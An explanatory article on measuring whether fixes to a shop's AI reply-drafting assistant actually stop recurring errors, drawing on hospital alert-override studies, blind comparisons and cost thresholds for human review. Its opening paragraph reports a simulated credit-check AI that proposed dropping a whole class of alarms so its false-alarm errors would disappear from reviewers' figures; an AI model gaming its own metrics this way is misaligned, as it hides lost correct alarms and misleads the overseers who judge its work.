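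Rejections can also fall because the system gives reviewers less to reject. In a simulation in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), an AI system for credit checks proposed changes to its own rules. The largest group of visible errors was false alarms of one kind, and the system first proposed to stop raising that kind of alarm altogether. The errors would have disappeared from the figures, because reviewers can only mark an alarm as false if the system raises it, but any correct alarms of that kind would have been lost too. The system's tests blocked the change. Training can similarly make a language model's faults harder to spot.

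### What to count instead

Five other measures give a better picture. The figures below are invented and cover four weeks in which reviewers rejected 800 drafts.

| Measure | Calculation | The shop's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate of an error pattern | Drafts with the fault after the change, divided by drafts in which it could have occurred | 10 of 100 drafts about returns |
| Usable reasons | Rejections that the maintainer can understand without asking the reviewer, divided by all rejections | 680 of 800 |
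| Rejections that led to a change | Rejections in a pattern that someone has tried to fix, divided by those with usable reasons | 510 of 680 |
| Time to fix | Median time from a pattern's first rejection to the change going live | 9 days |
| New errors | Faults that the fix may have caused, before and after it | 2, then 9 |

The recurrence rate matters most, because a change can go live without fixing the error. In *LLM-as-RNN* (2026), a model rewrote its own notes after learning that a prediction was wrong, but 45.2% of the errors persisted in the next prediction. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested systems that store information in advance and found that they repeated outdated facts on most items, even when given the corrections. Stating in a correction which question it answered helped a great deal, but the systems adopted false corrections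 worded that way almost as readily.

People given a box for reasons may not enter usable ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million cases in which staff at two Saudi hospitals dismissed a medication warning. Staff gave no reason in 37.7% of cases and chose "physician approved override" in another 43.3%, which gives a maintainer no information about the warning. They typed something in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

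Not every rejection should lead to a change to the assistant, so the shop shouldn't aim for 100% on the third measure. But if the figure is low and reviewers are giving plenty of usable reasons, the delay lies with whoever maintains the assistant, not with the reviewers.

A known fault does more harm the longer it takes to fix. Reviewers reject 38 false promises about sale items a week and miss about 16 more, so about 16 customers get a wrong answer each week until the fault is fixed. The shop should also report the age of unfixed patterns, because a median that covers only completed fixes will look better if the team avoids its hardest problems.

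People tend to check whether the old fault has gone, so they can easily miss new errors. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an AI agent that saved lessons from earlier tasks. One lesson was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items a page, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had completed without the lesson. The lesson had looked trustworthy because many separate attempts had produced it. The developers rewrote it by hand so that the agent would continue until a page came back empty, and the agent then completed the task.

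The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) checks for such damage after every prompt change. If the pass rate falls, it collects the newly failed cases and tries to fix both the original problem and the new failures. After three unsuccessful attempts, it restores the last version that worked. The shop's maintainer can do much the same with the regression set. She should also keep a list of failed fixes, clearly marked as failures. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), models proposed changes that tests had already rejected, though less often when those changes were explicitly marked as failed in the history.

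### A blind comparison of 800 drafts

To measure the recurrence rate, the software randomly picks 400 drafts from the month before the fix and 400 from the month after. It uses the assistant's original wording, removes dates and version numbers, and shuffles the drafts. Reviewers who don't know which version produced each draft then record whether it states a refund right that the policy doesn't give, and whether it refuses a refund that the policy does give. At three minutes a draft, this takes 40 hours, more than three weeks of the team's analysis time, so the shop should save it for costly faults.

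The reviewers find wrong refund rules in 32 of the earlier drafts (8%) and 10 of the later ones (2.5%). The drop is 5.5 percentage points, and its uncertainty comes from the size of the two samples:

standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 400) ≈ 0.0157

95% interval = 0.055 ± 1.96 × 0.0157, or about 2.4 to 8.6 points.

Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. In a week of 1,000 drafts, the shop could expect between 24 and 86 fewer with this fault.

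Reviewers will still miss some errors, but because they don't know which version wrote a draft, they have no reason to be more lenient with the new ones. If they miss a fifth of the errors in both groups, the true rates are 10% and about 3.1%, so the fault is still about two-thirds less common. Hiding the version doesn't help if the new version's errors are subtler, so the shop should also check complaints and the results of slow second readings.

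The total hides an important difference between causes.

| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule for sale items | 20 | 1 |
| No policy for orders paid partly with vouchers | 6 | 7 |
| Miscounted days | 6 | 2 |
| All wrong refund rules | 32 | 10 |

The new instructions have nearly eliminated the errors about sale items. Most of the remaining errors are about vouchers, and these continue because the policy owner still hasn't decided what the correct answer is. Errors in counting days fell from six to two, but that could easily be luck.

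Meanwhile, the number of drafts that wrongly refuse a refund has risen from two to nine. If the fix had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen. That isn't strong evidence of a new fault, but the nine drafts are quick to read, and several may misapply the new rule for sale items.

Even if none of the 400 later drafts contained the fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or seven or eight drafts a week. For a fault as rare as the request for card details, the comparison is almost useless, so the shop has to rely on repeated tests and automatic checks.

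### When both versions should run at the same time

A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else important changed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) describe a case from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its software warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions don't match an infection. In April 2023, staff began dismissing this warning far more often, although nobody had changed it and a technical team found no error in its logic. The jump came around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. If someone had edited the warning that month, a before-and-after comparison would have made the edit look responsible for the jump.

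The shop could make a similar mistake if a sale ends during the comparison. Suppose 100 of the 400 earlier drafts concern returns but only 50 of the later ones do. The share of returns drafts with wrong refund rules then falls from 32% to 20%, which is proportionally a much smaller improvement than the overall drop from 8% to 2.5%.

The shop should therefore compare both versions at the same time if the season, policy, model or staff is changing, or if it expects only a small effect. For two weeks, software can assign each customer message at random to the old or new version, as Cursor did when it tested Composer, while reviewers read every draft. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a hospital trial that ran two versions of an alert about beta blockers, a type of heart medicine, side by side, so a change in season or policy would have affected both. Clinicians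 accepted 66 of 106 redesigned alerts instead of dismissing them outright, compared with 17 of 59 commercial ones. They prescribed the medicine after 15 of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones.

If the old version makes false promises, the shop may not want to keep using it on live messages. It can instead have both versions answer the same 400 stored messages and show the drafts only to reviewers. Both versions then get equally hard questions, but the shop can't see how customers react, such as whether a curt reply leads to more follow-up messages.

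Using an unusually bad week as the baseline can also make a useless edit look effective. If the true rate stays constant and reviewers reject 60 refund drafts in an average week, the worst of twelve weeks will typically have about 72 rejections through chance alone. A maintainer who edits the instructions after that week will probably see rejections fall by about a sixth, even if the edit does nothing. This effect, called regression to the mean, is common because bad weeks prompt people to act. The shop should use the average of several weeks, chosen before anyone looks at the results, and leave out the week that prompted the edit.

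### What hospitals learned from dismissed alerts

Hospitals were collecting rejections with reasons long before companies used language models. Their software shows an alert when a patient's record meets certain conditions, and a clinician can override it and sometimes type a comment. These alerts mostly follow rules that people wrote, so once someone corrects a rule's logic, that fault should stay fixed until the rule or its data changes. A language model may still make the same mistake in some drafts after a correction, so the shop should expect its fixes to be less dependable than a hospital's.

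*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) examined nearly 22 months of alerts at Partners HealthCare in Boston. Staff had seen alerts from 282 rules, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. For each of those 120, one researcher checked up to 50 comments against patients' records and the rule's logic, and a second reviewed the conclusions. Of these rules, 62 had fired at least once contrary to their stated logic, and another 13 had failed to account for something important in a patient's record. At least 27% of the 282 rules were therefore faulty. Rules with fewer than ten comments were not checked and may also have had faults.

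The researchers then tested quicker ways to find the faulty rules. Ranking rules by how often an alert received a comment did no better than chance, and only 8 of the top 20 were faulty. Ranking them by the share of comments with annoyed words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. One clinician wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" because an alert recommended a beta blocker for a patient already taking one. The rule's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol's drug class.

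The repairs had uneven effects. One alert warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered text instead of a number, and correcting it cut the weekly alerts from 977 to 474. Another told doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine even when the patient was only using eye drops. Excluding the eye drops removed a real mistake but didn't significantly reduce the number of alerts. A team that judged repairs only by the number of alerts would have called the second one a failure. Aaron and colleagues didn't track how the rules' faults changed over time, so they don't know how often repaired faults came back.

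Vanderbilt University Medical Center went further with a programme called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, reports that the centre's 419 alerts appeared 488,425 times a week in total and that staff accepted only 1.5% of them. In two rounds in 2020, 24 volunteers, mostly clinicians with some training in the software, chose alerts to improve. They studied each alert's logic, the comments and the medical evidence, discussed possible changes with colleagues, then tested and released the changes. The organisers awarded prizes and points, with more points for evaluating a change than for designing or building it.

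The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts, modified 42, turned off ten and left 32 unchanged. McCoy and colleagues estimate that this removed 71,227 alerts a week, but 40,813 came from turning off a single unnecessary alert about chronic care. They adjusted for the pandemic and other outside changes by looking at alerts that nobody had modified. If the unmodified alerts fell by 20%, they counted only 80% of the drop in the modified ones.

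That adjustment works for an alert that someone turned off, but it overstates the effect of modifying one that still appears. Suppose a modified alert falls from 100 a week to 50 while the others fall by 20%. Without the modification it would probably have fallen to 80, so the change removed 30 alerts, not the 40 the method gives. The programme also steered volunteers towards alerts that appeared often, and some of these might have become less frequent anyway. Fewer alerts doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong ones, since a hospital could reach zero by turning off the useful warnings too.

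Fatigue affects the two kinds of review in opposite ways. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in which British nurses who saw more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than those who saw fewer than ten. Tired reviewers at the shop would probably reject less, because the quickest way past a draft is to accept it, whereas the quickest way past a hospital alert is to override it.

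### Early results for generative AI

Good measurements of recurrence seem to be scarce for generative AI. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, whose Hyperscribe tool turns recordings of medical appointments into updates to patients' records. In response to clinicians' comments, the company changed prompts, data formats, buttons and its speech-recognition supplier. Error reports fell from 78.6% of feedback in September to 30.0% in December, which the researchers take as a sign that the process was working.

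Their controlled tests are less encouraging. They ran seven versions of the tool on the same 823 cases and scored the results against criteria that clinicians wrote. The original and three versions with changed prompts or formats had median scores of 83% to 84%. The median reached about 95% only when the company switched to newer underlying models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models improved quality more than the prompt and format changes did.

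Some individual fixes may still have worked, because a median score for whole notes may not show that one fault has stopped. For example, complaints that the tool had confused a patient with a relative almost stopped after one release. But there had been only eight complaints about mistaken speakers, and the company had changed both the prompt and the speech recognition, so nobody can tell which change helped. The live percentages are based on just 107 comments and reflect what clinicians chose to write about rather than how often the tool made errors.

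Other work mostly measures things other than whether errors recur. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, which closely resemble the shop's drafts. Researchers commonly measured message length and how much clinicians edited the messages. Less editing might mean that the drafts were better or that clinicians were less careful. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports how much people used a tool at Duke University's hospitals but, by design, includes no new test of how well it performs.

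### When to cut, keep or increase review

Once the shop has a recurrence rate, it can decide how much review an error pattern still needs. Checking a draft for a fault pays if

recurrence rate > cost of checking one draft / (catch rate × cost of one missed error).

Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour. Reading a whole draft takes eight minutes, or $4, and checking only what it tells the customer about refunds takes two minutes, or $1. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors and each missed error costs $40, a full reading saves more than it costs when the error rate is above about 14%, and the short check does when the rate is above 3.6%. Before the fix, 32% of drafts about returns had a wrong refund rule, so a full reading was worth its cost for that error alone. At an error rate of 10%, only the short check would be worth its cost.

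But the shop shouldn't cut review based on that 10% alone. With only 100 drafts, the true rate could be as high as 17%, which is above the threshold for a full reading. If 400 drafts about returns gave the same 10%, the interval would run from about 7% to 13%. A full reading also catches other faults, so the shop should add up what those would cost before it replaces the reading with a short check.

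The rules for each pattern could be these:

- Cut review by one step when the top of the interval is below the threshold in two samples at least a month apart, the catch rate has held steady and the fix hasn't caused costly new errors. The steps go from a full reading to a short check, then to the random sample that reviewers always read.
- Keep review as it is when the interval includes the threshold or the sample contains too few relevant drafts.
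- Increase review when the bottom of the interval is above the threshold for a fuller check, when complaints show that reviewers are missing the fault, or when someone changes the model, the policy or the relevant instructions.

The last condition matters because old faults often return with an update. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar faults at different hospitals, including some that followed system upgrades and changes to medical codes. The shop could go back to full readings for two weeks after each such change.

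Rare but serious faults need a separate rule. If each missed request for card details costs $2,000, the short check is worth its cost even when only one draft in 1,000 has the fault. A program that blocks any draft asking for a card number would cost far less, and the shop should leave it on permanently.

More review won't help if nobody acts on the rejections. If reviewers have given clear reasons for rejecting the same kind of error for three months and nothing has changed, as with the voucher orders, the policy owner should settle the question or have staff write those replies themselves.
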